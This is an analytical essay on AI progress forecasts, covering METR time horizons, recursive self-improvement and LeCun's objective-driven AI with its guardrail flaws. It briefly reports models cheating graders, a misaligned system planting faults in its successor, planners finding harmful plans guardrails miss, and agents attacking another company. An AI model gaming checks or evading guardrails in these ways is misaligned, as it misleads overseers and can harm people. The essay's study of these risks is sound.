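An error that grows with task length matters more, and METR's time estimates probably contain one. METR calculates that four-fifths of its researchers' estimates lie within a factor of four of the true time. The longest estimates are therefore likely to be partly overestimates, which inflates the newest models' results most. One correction would cut the strongest models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out any reduction from zero to 60%. At the recent pace, models would make up even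 a 60% cut in about five months.

Cheating also affects the results. A model may get the marking program to report success without doing the task, so METR searches the runs for such tricks and people check the suspicious ones. Cheating complicated METR's measurement of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, and METR did not regard the resulting figures as robust. Counting cheating as success overstates what the model can do, but counting it as failure may understate it, since the model might have solved some of those tasks without cheating.

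The psychologist Gary Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, thinks a 50% success rate is too low a bar. Nobody would employ an accountant who got half of their tax returns wrong. METR replies that horizons at an 80% success rate have grown nearly as fast as those at 50%, and it expects horizons at higher levels of reliability to follow. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised needs to know those horizons, but METR has not measured them, because a 99% horizon would require many more very short tasks.

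### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks come with clear instructions and a definite test of success. An office task may depend on a conversation from last month or on a colleague who hasn't replied, and people may disagree about whether it was done well. METR found that agents do worse on its messier tasks, and much worse when people judge the whole result than when a program scores it.

Benchmark results can now be compared with company records of real work. Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to estimate the length of research tasks that agents could complete 80% of the time. He gets about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates based on benchmarks are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively.

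Part of this gap comes from how task length is timed. Naam cites an estimate that an expert in the right field may work up to ten times as fast as METR's testers, so the same job counts as shorter inside a company. A tenfold correction would leave about a threefold gap at OpenAI. Even the full thirty-threefold gap amounts to only five doublings, or 20 months if each takes four months. Naam's more serious claim is that the real-world horizon also grows more slowly, in which case the gap widens every month.

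OpenAI's own figures partly support him. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* reports that between March and October 2026, the share of research tasks that agents completed without help rose from 23% to 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks and from 13% to 35% for four-to-eight-hour tasks. Agents in October did better on the longer tasks than agents in March did on tasks half as long. Putting these numbers into METR's formula gives a 50% horizon that grew from about 50 minutes to a little over two hours, doubling every five months. But in the same fit, the 80% horizon grew only from about 13 minutes to 16, which means the agents were still almost as likely as before to fail at short tasks.

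The second result is fragile because it extrapolates from tasks of several hours to tasks of a few minutes. The mix of work may also have changed, since people tend to give a better assistant harder tasks. Still, other evidence points to poor reliability. On ShellBench, a test built around emails, calendars and bills, the best agents failed more than a third of attempts, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. GPT-6 Astra, the top scorer, succeeded in all three identical runs on fewer than half of the tasks.

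Improvement is least visible in judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR, in its November update, asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and that its staff found none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both evaluations are new, so they show current performance but not a trend.

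Some evidence suggests that time horizons are growing outside software too. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) applied the method to other work, including self-driving and computer use. METR found similar exponential trends, starting from very different levels, and expects horizons across all paid work to differ by factors of hundreds or thousands. Many of those tests had sparser data than METR's own, and they also relied on measurable success.

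### More work, but how much more output?

An agent can do many tasks without adding much to what an organisation finishes. OpenAI reports more measurable research activity, but TechRadar notes that this does not by itself show that science is progressing faster. Researchers often have to correct work that looked complete. If agents take an hour to write code that used to take a day, but checking it and deciding what to build next take as long as before, the organisation's output rises far less than the amount of code.

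METR tried to measure completed improvements directly with the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers had cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two minutes. METR gave six AI models a highly optimised version and up to $10,000 each. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that GPT-5.5 sped up training by about 1% and Claude Opus 4.8 by about 1.5%. People had spent roughly $2,500 of labour per percentage point of speedup, though METR considers that figure very uncertain.

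These are small gains on a task with a clear score, where agents should do well. The newer models did improve on the older ones in the comparison, GPT-5 and Opus 4.1, which made no real progress. This was a single contest that volunteers had already worked on for two years, so we can't tell from it how agents would do on less explored problems. But it does show that agents with a horizon of many hours can still add very little to what people already know.

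### Power, chips and money

The trend has continued partly because developers spend more each year on computing power. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the recent acceleration at Anthropic. If spending stops growing, the progress that depends on that growth will slow. Chip factories and power stations also take years to build, whatever a company is willing to pay.

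Reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and developers reward its successes, may reach a limit sooner. *METR Time Horizons* argues that the fast pace should end in 2026 or 2027, once this training takes up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer can do fifty times as much of it on the same budget by raising its share from 1% to 50%, but the share can then double only once more, and further growth has to come from a larger budget. The doubling time reported in November, 3.6 months (about 110 days), is a little longer than 89 days, but the difference is too small, and the task sets too different, to count as the predicted slowdown.

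Using the agents is also expensive. TechRadar reports that OpenAI researchers' median daily spending on coding agents rose from $1,500 in September to $2,400 in October. If it kept growing by 60% a month, it would pass $600,000 a day within a year. OpenAI will obviously not pay that, so either prices per task must fall or growth in use must slow.

METR's researchers, who spent 11 weeks inside Anthropic this autumn, saw no major brake on progress in computing power, data or algorithms over the next 12 months, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). They said they were not confident of this and had changed their minds several times. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the researchers found most informative, so readers can't check their reasoning. In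 *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) thinks the findings rule out the view that a shortage of computing power already holds research back severely, but he still considers a later shortage plausible. A year without a major brake would allow a little over three doublings, enough to go from a work week to about ten weeks. Reaching a work year would take longer than the 12 months METR's researchers considered.

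### What is left of "decades"?

METR's 50% horizon would not reach a work year until 2046 if each doubling from now on took about three and a half years instead of 3.6 months. Shortages of power or money could slow progress that much, but the series shows no sign of it yet. "Decades" therefore looks improbable for well-specified software work. Doubts about METR's human timings or its curve would shift the date by months, or a year or two at most, which is too little to make "decades" probable.

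The slow growth of reliability in real work gives "decades" more support. If agents' 80% horizon at OpenAI really rose from 13 to 16 minutes in seven months, at that rate it would not reach 2,000 hours until about 2046. But this forecast is weak evidence, because it would move to 2034 if OpenAI had recorded 33% success on the longer tasks in October instead of 35%. Based on the same records, the 50% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in late 2030.

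LeCun can also reply that nearly all of this evidence concerns software and mathematics, which he already treats as exceptions. The trends do not bear on his claim about the physical world, and the results on judgement fit his expectation that progress will be slower where nothing can check the answer. But the trends do make it harder to treat software and mathematics as minor exceptions.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) say that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems can complete software projects of several weeks by themselves. Language models drafted their RAND report, *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, and researchers checked it. GPT-6 Astra's reported 50% horizon, one work week on mostly tidy tasks, falls short of several weeks. At the reported pace, the 50% horizon would reach four weeks around April 2027.

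## Would AI that does AI research make the last steps fast?

Extending METR's trend line assumes that progress will continue at its recent rate. Progress might speed up if AI systems took over AI research, because better systems would do the research faster and so produce still better systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement. If it works well enough, the step from machines that match people to machines that far surpass them could be much quicker than the steps before it. Superintelligence could then arrive soon after human-level AI, even if human-level AI itself takes a long time.

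### From Good's machine to automated researchers

In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good imagined an "ultraintelligent machine" that surpassed the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good thought an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow. He called the ultraintelligent machine the last invention people would ever need to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

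Good's explosion begins with a machine better than everyone at everything, but the current version of the argument needs only AI that can do the work of an AI company's research staff. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, September 2026) sets out this version. Its 22 authors include Hinton and Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic, two companies that are trying to automate AI research. They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that packs years of advances into months or less. They focus on software because a company can put a better model to work on research almost at once, while better chips need factories that take years to build.

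The paper estimates how many automated researchers one company could run. OpenAI can generate about 10^13 tokens a day, and in one set of tests agents used about 500,000 tokens on research tasks of up to eight hours. At that rate, OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way, the range is 2 million to 200 million, compared with the thousands of researchers that leading companies employ now. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would need no more computing power than today's and that no capacity would go to customers. Millions of researchers would also duplicate one another's work, so they would not produce thousands of times as much as today's researchers.

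### When would the loop speed up?

More researchers make more discoveries, but the easy discoveries come first, so later ones take more work. Economists summarise this balance with a number, r, which is how many times software efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles once.

Suppose AI does all the research, and software that is twice as efficient lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. In the simplest model, each doubling of efficiency needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last, but a workforce twice as large does it. The time per doubling therefore changes by a factor of

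2^(1/r) / 2 = 2^(1/r − 1)

If r is 1.5, the next doubling takes 1.59 times as much work as the last one, so a workforce twice as large finishes it in 0.79 times as long. If r is 0.7, the next doubling takes 2.69 times as much work, and the doubled workforce needs 1.35 times as long.

The first doubling in the table takes 4.5 months, which is Chan and colleagues' figure for how long better software now takes to double the efficiency of training. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

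| r | Each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Length of the tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 times as long | 20 years | about 5 years 5 months |
| 1 | the same | 3 years 9 months | 4.5 months |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 20 months | 17 days |

If r stayed at 1.5, the model would fit infinitely many doublings into 22 months. That is impossible, so r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues acknowledge. Nobody knows how much improvement would come before that. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives a cautionary example from 1960, when three researchers fitted a similar curve to two thousand years of world population. Their curve reached infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Population growth instead began to slow within about a decade of their paper, because people had fewer children.

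The best-known estimates of r for AI come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, who studied three areas of AI research and got central values between 1.2 and 1.9. For two of the areas, the 90% range extends below 1, in one case down to 0.38. The evidence therefore leans towards acceleration but doesn't rule out a process that fades.

Chan and colleagues average these estimates and calculate that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation. However, their averages imply that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, which is odd if researchers duplicate one another's work. If doubling the number of researchers only doubled the pace, as the table assumes, then with the same r, progress would become ten times as fast in nearly two years. This correction is small compared with the uncertainty about r.

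The data behind r have a more serious weakness. Companies' computing power grew rapidly over the same years as their software improved, so some of the improvement attributed to researchers may have come from the additional computing power. If so, r would be lower with a fixed stock of chips. The estimates also count researchers by how many people published papers in an area, which could bias r either way. Most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training, and including them could raise r.

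### What could stop it

Even with r above 1, automated researchers need chips for their experiments. According to one estimate in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026), about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and 10% to final training runs. If ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones, researchers must test them at large scale, and those tests need more computing as models grow. Chan and colleagues say the limited evidence suggests that software alone could not cause an explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs. More efficient software would not remove the obstacle by itself, because it reduces the computing needed for experiments and training runs by the same proportion. It is unclear whether experiments have to grow this way, since researchers can already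 predict some results from very small models.

Experiments also take time. A leading model's training run can last three months or more, far longer than the 17 days in the table's last row. Companies can avoid some of this delay by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, and more efficient training shortens the runs, but nobody has shown how much time either method can save.

Some research tasks may be much harder to automate than others. Cunningham and colleagues describe a system whose total computation is the sum of two necessary processes. Suppose both use the same amount, and AI then reduces one to a thousandth of what it was. The total falls by only about half, and improving that process further gains almost nothing. They call the result a growth spurt, because progress speeds up and then stalls until AI can improve the other process too. Spurts are most likely in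 tasks whose results are easy to check, such as making a program run faster, and less likely in inventing a new design for the whole network.

An acceleration could also be limited to some fields. If law, medicine and management need data that better algorithms can't supply, AI might become very good at improving algorithms but progress more slowly in those fields. AI could then improve itself recursively without becoming superintelligent, at least for a time.

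### What the companies report

People disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun partly because they define it differently. In a July note on the website of METR (2026), two of the economics paper's authors write that some people use the term for any help AI gives to AI research, while others reserve it for faster-than-exponential growth or for research without people. It began long ago if any help counts, but it hasn't begun if the research must be done without people.

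Anthropic reports that AI wrote over 80% of the code it approved in May 2026, up from a few per cent in January 2025. Its automation index is a stricter measure: the share of research work that AI completes with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1% in March to 26% in August, though Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. If that work had taken 26% of researchers' time and now took none, research would go about 1.35 times as fast. AI also helps with the other 74%, so the index doesn't give the overall speed-up.

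OpenAI said in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined tasks of a few days under human direction. That definition allows for a lot of help, and in October OpenAI's agents still needed help to finish most four-to-eight-hour tasks. Chan and colleagues also note that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days.

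Results on whole research projects are mixed. One automated system generated ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading conference, where standards can be lower than for the main programme. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents the questions behind unpublished papers in two case studies. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Two cases are too few to establish a success rate, but they are consistent with the weakness in judgement that METR found when it asked models to design new tests.

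### Has research sped up?

In an 11-week investigation at Anthropic, METR found that the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The researchers were confident that the cause was not faster growth in the computing power used to train models. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

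The 1.9 estimate depends on how the benchmarks are analysed. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other methods give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4. Infobae reports that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that METR said progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow. Both would make the acceleration look larger than it is.

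Much of the evidence also comes from models the public has never used. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the blogger thezvi concedes that someone looking only at released models could argue that the pace hasn't changed, apart from a jump with Claude Mythos. In its system cards, the safety documents it publishes with its models, Anthropic had estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 in September and then about 1.7. METR's figure is higher partly because it includes newer, unreleased models. So the rise from 1.5 to 1.9 over about six weeks doesn't mean research sped up by that much in that time.

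In informal polls, Anthropic staff using the company's best internal model said they were about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. If AI accounts for 80% of a 1.9-fold acceleration, AI alone makes progress only about 1.7 times as fast. Exaggeration probably explains part of the gap. METR called the polls very weak evidence, and in May METR (2026) had criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report for its small sample and how it framed its questions. The rest of the gap may be real gains that don't speed up overall progress, because a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for chips and experiments.

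Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-assisted research that doubles the pace of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that in a filing with the US securities regulator on 10 November, the company said it had met this threshold. The company based that judgment on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed from current ones. In its document on Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, it said that this model had probably not met the threshold.

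### A doubling is not yet an explosion

Research can go twice as fast without the process being able to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues call an acceleration self-sustaining if it would continue with no growth in staff, chips or other outside inputs. They test for this by multiplying three quantities:

(return to research) × (effect of better AI on research effort) × (effect of better software on AI ability) > 1

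The first is about 1, since software efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. The third is about 6.5, measured with the Epoch Capabilities Index. The second must therefore exceed 1/6.5, so each extra point on the index has to raise research productivity by more than about 15%. The paper estimates from engineers' reports of their own productivity that the actual figure has been about 9% since coding agents appeared.

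The index has recently risen by 14 points a year. At that pace, research productivity would multiply about sevenfold each year if each point raised it by 15%, and a little over threefold if by 9%.

These numbers make the product about 0.6. Suppose a company permanently adds enough staff to make its software 10% more efficient than it would otherwise be. The better models then contribute another 6%, the models built with those contribute 3.6%, and so on, for a total of about 25%. The loop multiplies the gain from the added staff by two and a half, but the further gains die out unless staff and chips keep growing. METR's twofold acceleration is compatible with such a loop, so it doesn't by itself show that an explosion has started.

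The 0.6 figure also does not show that a self-sustaining acceleration is far off. The paper finds that the effect of better AI on research has been rising, and it does not rule out such an acceleration in the near future. It calls its calculation very rough, and the 9% relies on engineers' reports of their own gains, a kind of evidence METR distrusts. If engineers overstate those gains, the real product is lower. The paper also found no data on how much companies spend running AI agents for research. Companies could narrow the uncertainty by publishing how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI agents.

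### Why the sceptics expect a slower climb

LeCun told Lex Fridman in 2024 that human-level AI would arrive gradually, not as a single event. He expected progress on several separate problems, including learning from video, memory, reasoning and planning, and then more years of making the solutions work together. This describes human research well, but it doesn't settle how long the same problems would take millions of automated researchers, if a company had them. LeCun's stronger argument is that these researchers would be language models, which he thinks lack the understanding needed to invent the systems that would replace them. World models for robots also need slow tests in the physical world, which more software can't speed up.

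The mathematician Sergiu Klainerman (2026) makes a related argument about new ideas in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* He accepts that AI systems have already improved algorithms used in their own training, but points out that people set the objectives. He asks what measure of success would have led a machine from Newton's mechanics to general relativity. He compares this with attempts to make life from simple chemicals. Chemists can produce many of the parts of a cell but have never got them to sustain one another.

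The comparison is weaker than it looks because chemists have to start a process that has never run in a laboratory, while people already do AI research and companies can automate it one task at a time. Klainerman's point about new ideas is harder to answer. The software gains that economists measure come mostly from many improvements to known methods, and such improvements could produce much more progress without a new idea as fundamental as relativity. But if superintelligence needs a new design, as LeCun believes, improving the current one might not produce it, however fast the improvement.

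Naam, who disputes the benchmark trends, also doubts that the data show an intelligence explosion. In a September essay, *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?*, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. The October figures weaken that reading for long tasks. The economists who credit much of Anthropic's acceleration to growing inputs give him firmer support. METR's finding contradicts them less directly than it seems to, because it rules out only faster growth in training compute. Companies also buy computing power to run their agents, which may account for part of the acceleration. OpenAI said in July that the share of its research computing used to run agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

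However, the past year's forecasts did not overestimate the speed-up. According to thezvi, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher on AI risk, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and METR's team had not expected a substantial one. An intelligence explosion remains unproven, but a noticeable acceleration at one leading company is now more likely than not.

### How much time a warning would give

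Speed matters for control because people need time to notice that a system is behaving badly, find out why, agree on a remedy and test it. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in response to METR's report that the pace of progress determines how quickly the risks from advanced models grow (reported in ETV Bharat, *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026).

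At the tenfold pace that Chan and colleagues calculate, an investigation as long as METR's would span about two years of progress at today's rate. The company could have replaced the models studied several times by the time the investigators published. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now waits 14 days before allowing a new frontier model to help improve its successors. At the tenfold pace, even that wait would span nearly five months of progress at today's rate.

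AI would speed up some defences more than others. Chan and colleagues expect that in computer security AI might help defenders as quickly as attackers. In biology it could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, while people must manufacture vaccines and give them to one patient at a time. The pace of laws and treaties also depends on how quickly people negotiate them.

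The paper also gives reasons why this danger may be smaller. AI may surpass people in mathematics or hacking long before it does so in general, which would give society a longer warning. Even generally superhuman systems might have to wait for physical experiments, rare materials and official permits before they could change much outside a computer. Such systems could also speed up safety research, though whether it keeps pace depends partly on whether companies assign their automated researchers to it or use them all to build the next model.

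When research is automated, engineers who no longer write the training code also have fewer chances to spot faults in it and may gradually lose the skill to do so. A misaligned system that helps to build its successor could pass on its faults or deliberately plant new ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says that full recursive self-improvement might increase the risk of losing control. People who could not follow the research would have to rely on AI systems to check other AI systems, which Chan and colleagues describe as an unsolved problem. They would then depend on Good's condition, that the machine is willing to tell them how to control it, and would have little time to find out whether its advice was honest.

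## Why does LeCun expect superintelligent machines to stay subordinate?

LeCun believes that people can make superintelligent machines as docile as Good required, for two reasons. The first is that intelligence doesn't bring a wish to dominate. The second is that engineers can build a machine that can only pursue the objectives people give it, within limits people also set. If only the first is true, a superintelligent machine won't want power for its own sake but may still do things nobody intended, so control depends on the second.

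### Intelligence without ambition

The Decoder's *'Apex species'* reports that LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, wrote on social media that the debate about existential risk confuses intelligence with dominance. The smartest person in a company does not automatically become the boss. People form hierarchies because of an urge to dominate, which is stronger in some than in others and has, he wrote, "absolutely nothing to do with intelligence". He traces the urge to human evolution, according to *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte*, an October 2026 summary of his views in French. A social animal can gain food and mates by outranking others, so evolution could favour the urge in people's ancestors. Machines have no such ancestry, and LeCun adds that people would not design AI to compete with them for resources or make survival its main goal.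 He expects humans to remain the "apex species", with AI as a "supersmart-but-non-dominating staff member".

LeCun is right that ability and ambition are different things. The best chess programs beat every grandmaster and have no ambitions. But the comparison with a company is better evidence about motives than about control. A manager can give orders to cleverer employees because the company pays them, the courts enforce their contracts, and no employee is clever enough to get around those controls. A superintelligent machine might be clever enough, so the comparison doesn't show what would happen if a machine far more capable than its owners pursued something they opposed.

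A machine could also acquire something like the urge without evolving it. Language models learn from text written by people who have it, and LeCun himself says that these models "merely emulate" those people. Engineers could install drives deliberately. In his 2022 design, LeCun suggests giving robots equivalents of pain, hunger (when the battery runs low) and curiosity, along with satisfaction at influencing the world around them. An army might commission a machine to dominate its enemies. Critics add that a machine could seek power as a means to some other goal, a claim known as instrumental convergence, which LeCun does not address in his first argument.

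### How an objective-driven machine would choose

LeCun put his second argument most bluntly in a February 2026 reply to Bengio, quoted in the blog post *AI Development As Acceleration Stresses Institutional Wisdom* (2026). Bengio had argued that advanced AI should be more like a model that only makes predictions. LeCun recommended "the exact opposite". He thinks AI systems should have goals, and that engineers should design them so that they "can do nothing else but fulfilling the goals we give them". Those goals must include guardrails, which are costs or constraints meant to stop the system from choosing harmful actions. He calls this objective-driven AI, a name he had already used in slides for a talk at MIT (LeCun, 2023) to describe a design he published in 2022.

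LeCun (2022), in *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*, divided that design into modules:

- Perception turns readings from cameras and other sensors into an estimate of the present state of the world.
- The world model predicts how that state would change after a given series of actions. (LeCun wants to train it with JEPA.)
- The cost module gives each predicted state a single number, which is higher for worse states. One part of it, the intrinsic cost, is fixed: engineers write it, and no later training changes it. The other part, the critic, learns from experience to estimate future intrinsic costs, so that the machine doesn't have to simulate everything to the end.
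- The actor proposes actions and searches for the series with the lowest total cost.
- A configurator prepares the other modules for the task at hand, and a short-term memory stores states and their costs.

The machine plans by trying out a series of actions in its world model, and the cost module adds up the costs of the predicted states. The actor then changes the actions to lower the total, repeating this until it finds a series with a low total cost. The machine carries out only the first action or the first few, then observes the world again and makes a new plan. Engineers call this model-predictive control.

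The cost of a state s is a weighted sum:

C(s) = u₁IC₁(s) + u₂IC₂(s) + … + v₁TC₁(s) + v₂TC₂(s) + …

Each IC is a fixed cost, each TC is a learned one, and the u's and v's are their weights. Guardrails are among the fixed costs. Meta's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* gives "violation of hard-coded behavioral constraints" as an example, and LeCun's own list includes wielding dangerous tools. He insists that nobody may retrain or modify the fixed costs from outside, because the machine could then drift towards bad behaviour.

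LeCun and Bengio are closer on this point than their exchange suggests. LeCun's world model on its own is a predictor without goals, similar to what Bengio recommends. They disagree about whether to add objectives and an actor to it.

The design is attractive because the machine checks each plan before acting, even in a situation that no trainer foresaw. A language model has no such step, and its good behaviour depends on its training. LeCun (2024), in slides for a talk at Harvard, therefore asked for systems that are controllable and safe "By design, not by fine-tuning". In a Paris talk transcribed in *AMI not AGI?*, he added that language models rely on fine-tuning.

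### Two routes through a hospital

Suppose a robot cart must take medicine from a hospital's pharmacy to a ward. Plan A goes through a crowded waiting room. It is quick, with a task cost of 2, but the cart will probably knock into someone, which gives it a harm cost of 1. Plan B goes round by an empty corridor and has a task cost of 5 and no harm cost. If w is the weight on harm, the totals are

plan A: 2 + 1 × w

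plan B: 5 + 0 × w

The cart takes the plan with the lower total, so it chooses the empty corridor whenever w is above 3.

If the world model underestimates how much people move in a crowd and predicts only a tenth of the harm, Plan A's total becomes 2 + 0.1 × w, and the cart will go round only if w exceeds 30.

| Weight on harm | Plan A, all harm predicted | Plan A, a tenth predicted | Plan B | Route with all harm predicted | Route with a tenth predicted |
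|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2.1 | 5 | waiting room | waiting room |
| 4 | 6 | 2.4 | 5 | corridor | waiting room |
| 31 | 33 | 5.1 | 5 | corridor | corridor |

The engineers could set the weight very high to be safe, but then small overestimates of harm would keep the cart from moving. With a weight of 1,000, a wrongly predicted harm of 0.01 in the empty corridor adds 10 to plan B's total, bringing it to 15. If the total for leaving the medicine undelivered is 12, the cart stays in the pharmacy.

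A weighted sum also lets the machine trade harm for speed. With a weight of 4 and accurate predictions, the cart takes the corridor, but if building work there raises plan B's cost from 5 to 7, plan A again has the lower cost and the cart drives through the crowd. LeCun's reply to Bengio is stricter than his 2022 formula, because he says the system "must" abide by the guardrails. Engineers could meet that standard by making the cart reject any plan whose predicted harm exceeds a limit, however much time the plan would save. They could hardly set the limit at zero, since any trip through a hospital carries some risk of a collision. The limit also works only if the predictions are accurate. If the limit is 0.5 and the world model predicts a harm of 0.1 for plan A instead of 1, the cart may still choose plan A.

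### Harms nobody listed

If plan A would also block a fire exit, and no engineer has written a cost for that, the machine will count the cost as zero, and it will stay zero however large a weight it is multiplied by.

LeCun partly answers this in the 2022 paper, where he argues that an objective is easier to write than a complete set of behaviours and holds up better when conditions change. A single penalty for injuring people covers thousands of situations that nobody could list one by one, which is an advantage over rules such as "stop at every door". But that penalty doesn't cover theft, blackmail or a false entry in a patient's file, and the more a machine can do, the more kinds of harm its engineers have to foresee.

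LeCun's comments on the break-in at Hugging Face illustrate the difficulty, although the agents there were not built to his design. If the agents only did what their operators asked, as he maintains, then they could follow instructions and still attack another company, because nobody had effectively ruled that out. He told Forlini that such incidents are "totally preventable" with better design and oversight, and engineers can add the missing limit now that they know about it. TIME's *Yann LeCun* reports that he expects engineers to improve AI in this way over many years, as they did with jet aircraft. That approach works only if people survive the early mistakes and can still correct the machine afterwards.

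### Wrong predictions

A guardrail can act only on harm that the world model predicts. LeCun's kind of world model may be prone to miss some harms, because it learns to drop details it can't predict. Dropping the texture of a carpet is sensible, but a child about to run out from behind a trolley is also hard to predict. If the model's description of the scene omits the child, the cost module can't penalise a plan that would harm the child. The problem could be worse for long-range plans. In LeCun and Manyika, LeCun says that higher levels of planning must discard more detail to predict further ahead.

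He also expects future systems to estimate how reliable their own predictions are. A machine that knew it was unsure about the waiting room could go round it. However, LeCun brings up this ability to explain curiosity. He says a system that is uncertain what an action will do should take the action, observe the result and correct its model, as babies do when they throw toys from a high chair. In a hospital, a machine should usually avoid actions whose effects it can't predict. The 2022 paper recognises the danger and recommends learning as much as possible by watching, but an objective-driven machine would still need a rule for when it may experiment. Engineers could tell it to judge each plan by the worst outcome it considers possible, but a machine with a capable world model could predict a possible disaster for almost any plan, so it would do very little.

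### Learned costs and strong planners

Engineers can write a formula to detect a low battery but not human distress. LeCun suggests that robots might find people's pain unpleasant and joy in nearby people rewarding, but he doesn't specify how the robots would recognise either. Steve Byrnes, who works full-time on this kind of problem, tries to supply a method in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2023). He supposes that people would watch video from the robot and rate from 1 to 10 whether anyone nearby is happy, in pain or praising the robot. Engineers would train a network to reproduce the ratings, freeze it and put it in the cost module.

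Such a network will give wrong scores to some scenes unlike those that people rated, and the planner may find these errors because it searches for whatever scores best. Byrnes imagines a machine whose cost module favors films of happy people. The machine starts editing its own films and discovers that certain odd textures score very well. This is a flaw in the cost module, but the engineers have forbidden any change to that module while the machine is running. The critic can make similar errors, because it also has to judge plans unlike any it has learned from.

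A better planner is more likely to find a harmful plan that the guardrail misses. Suppose a learned guardrail recognises 999 out of 1,000 harmful plans, its misses are independent, and any harmful plan it misses has a lower cost than every safe plan. A planner that considers 10 harmful plans has a 1% chance of finding one that gets through. If it considers 1,000, the chance is 63%, and with 10,000 it is above 99.99%. Instead of searching at random, LeCun's actor can calculate how small changes to a plan would change its cost and make the changes that lower it, including those that lead to harmful plans the guardrail misses.

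One reader of Byrnes's post pointed out that the cost module might read the world model's internal description of a scene instead of the raw video. Byrnes agreed that this might reduce the first problem, but people would then have to rate descriptions they can't easily understand. The descriptions would also keep changing as the world model learned, while the cost module stayed the same. Another reader suggested training separate networks to translate the descriptions into text that people could inspect. Byrnes sees some promise in penalising plans that are too unfamiliar, though he worries that the obvious versions would stop the machine from discovering anything new. He considers the whole problem unsolved and isn't certain that it has a solution.

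### Weights, habits and owners

Two features of the 2022 design weaken the promise that the machine can only pursue its approved objectives. The first is the configurator, which adjusts the weights so the machine can focus on different subgoals at different times. The fixed costs can't change, but a guardrail has no effect if its weight drops to zero. Engineers could prevent this by blocking the configurator from changing the guardrail weights.

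The other is habit. Planning is slow, so LeCun also gives the machine a fast mode, which he compares to the quick, intuitive thinking that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called System 1. In this mode a network goes straight from perception to action, without using the world model or the costs. It learns by copying the planner's choices, so its actions will be about as safe as the planner's in familiar situations but may not be in strange ones. The machine could check each habitual action before carrying it out, but that would lose some of the speed that makes habits useful. V-JEPA 2 takes 16 seconds to plan each action, so a fast mode would be tempting.

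Owners are a harder problem than either. LeCun says that nobody outside may modify the fixed costs, but anyone with a copy of the software can edit them, and he wants people to have copies. TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026) describes AMI Labs as open source, and in a debate reported in The Decoder's *The case against predicting tokens to build AGI*, he called for open, objective-driven systems so that people would not have to rely on a few closed platforms. His answer to malicious owners is that well-behaved AI would defend everyone else, which depends on that AI winning rather than on how the machine is built.

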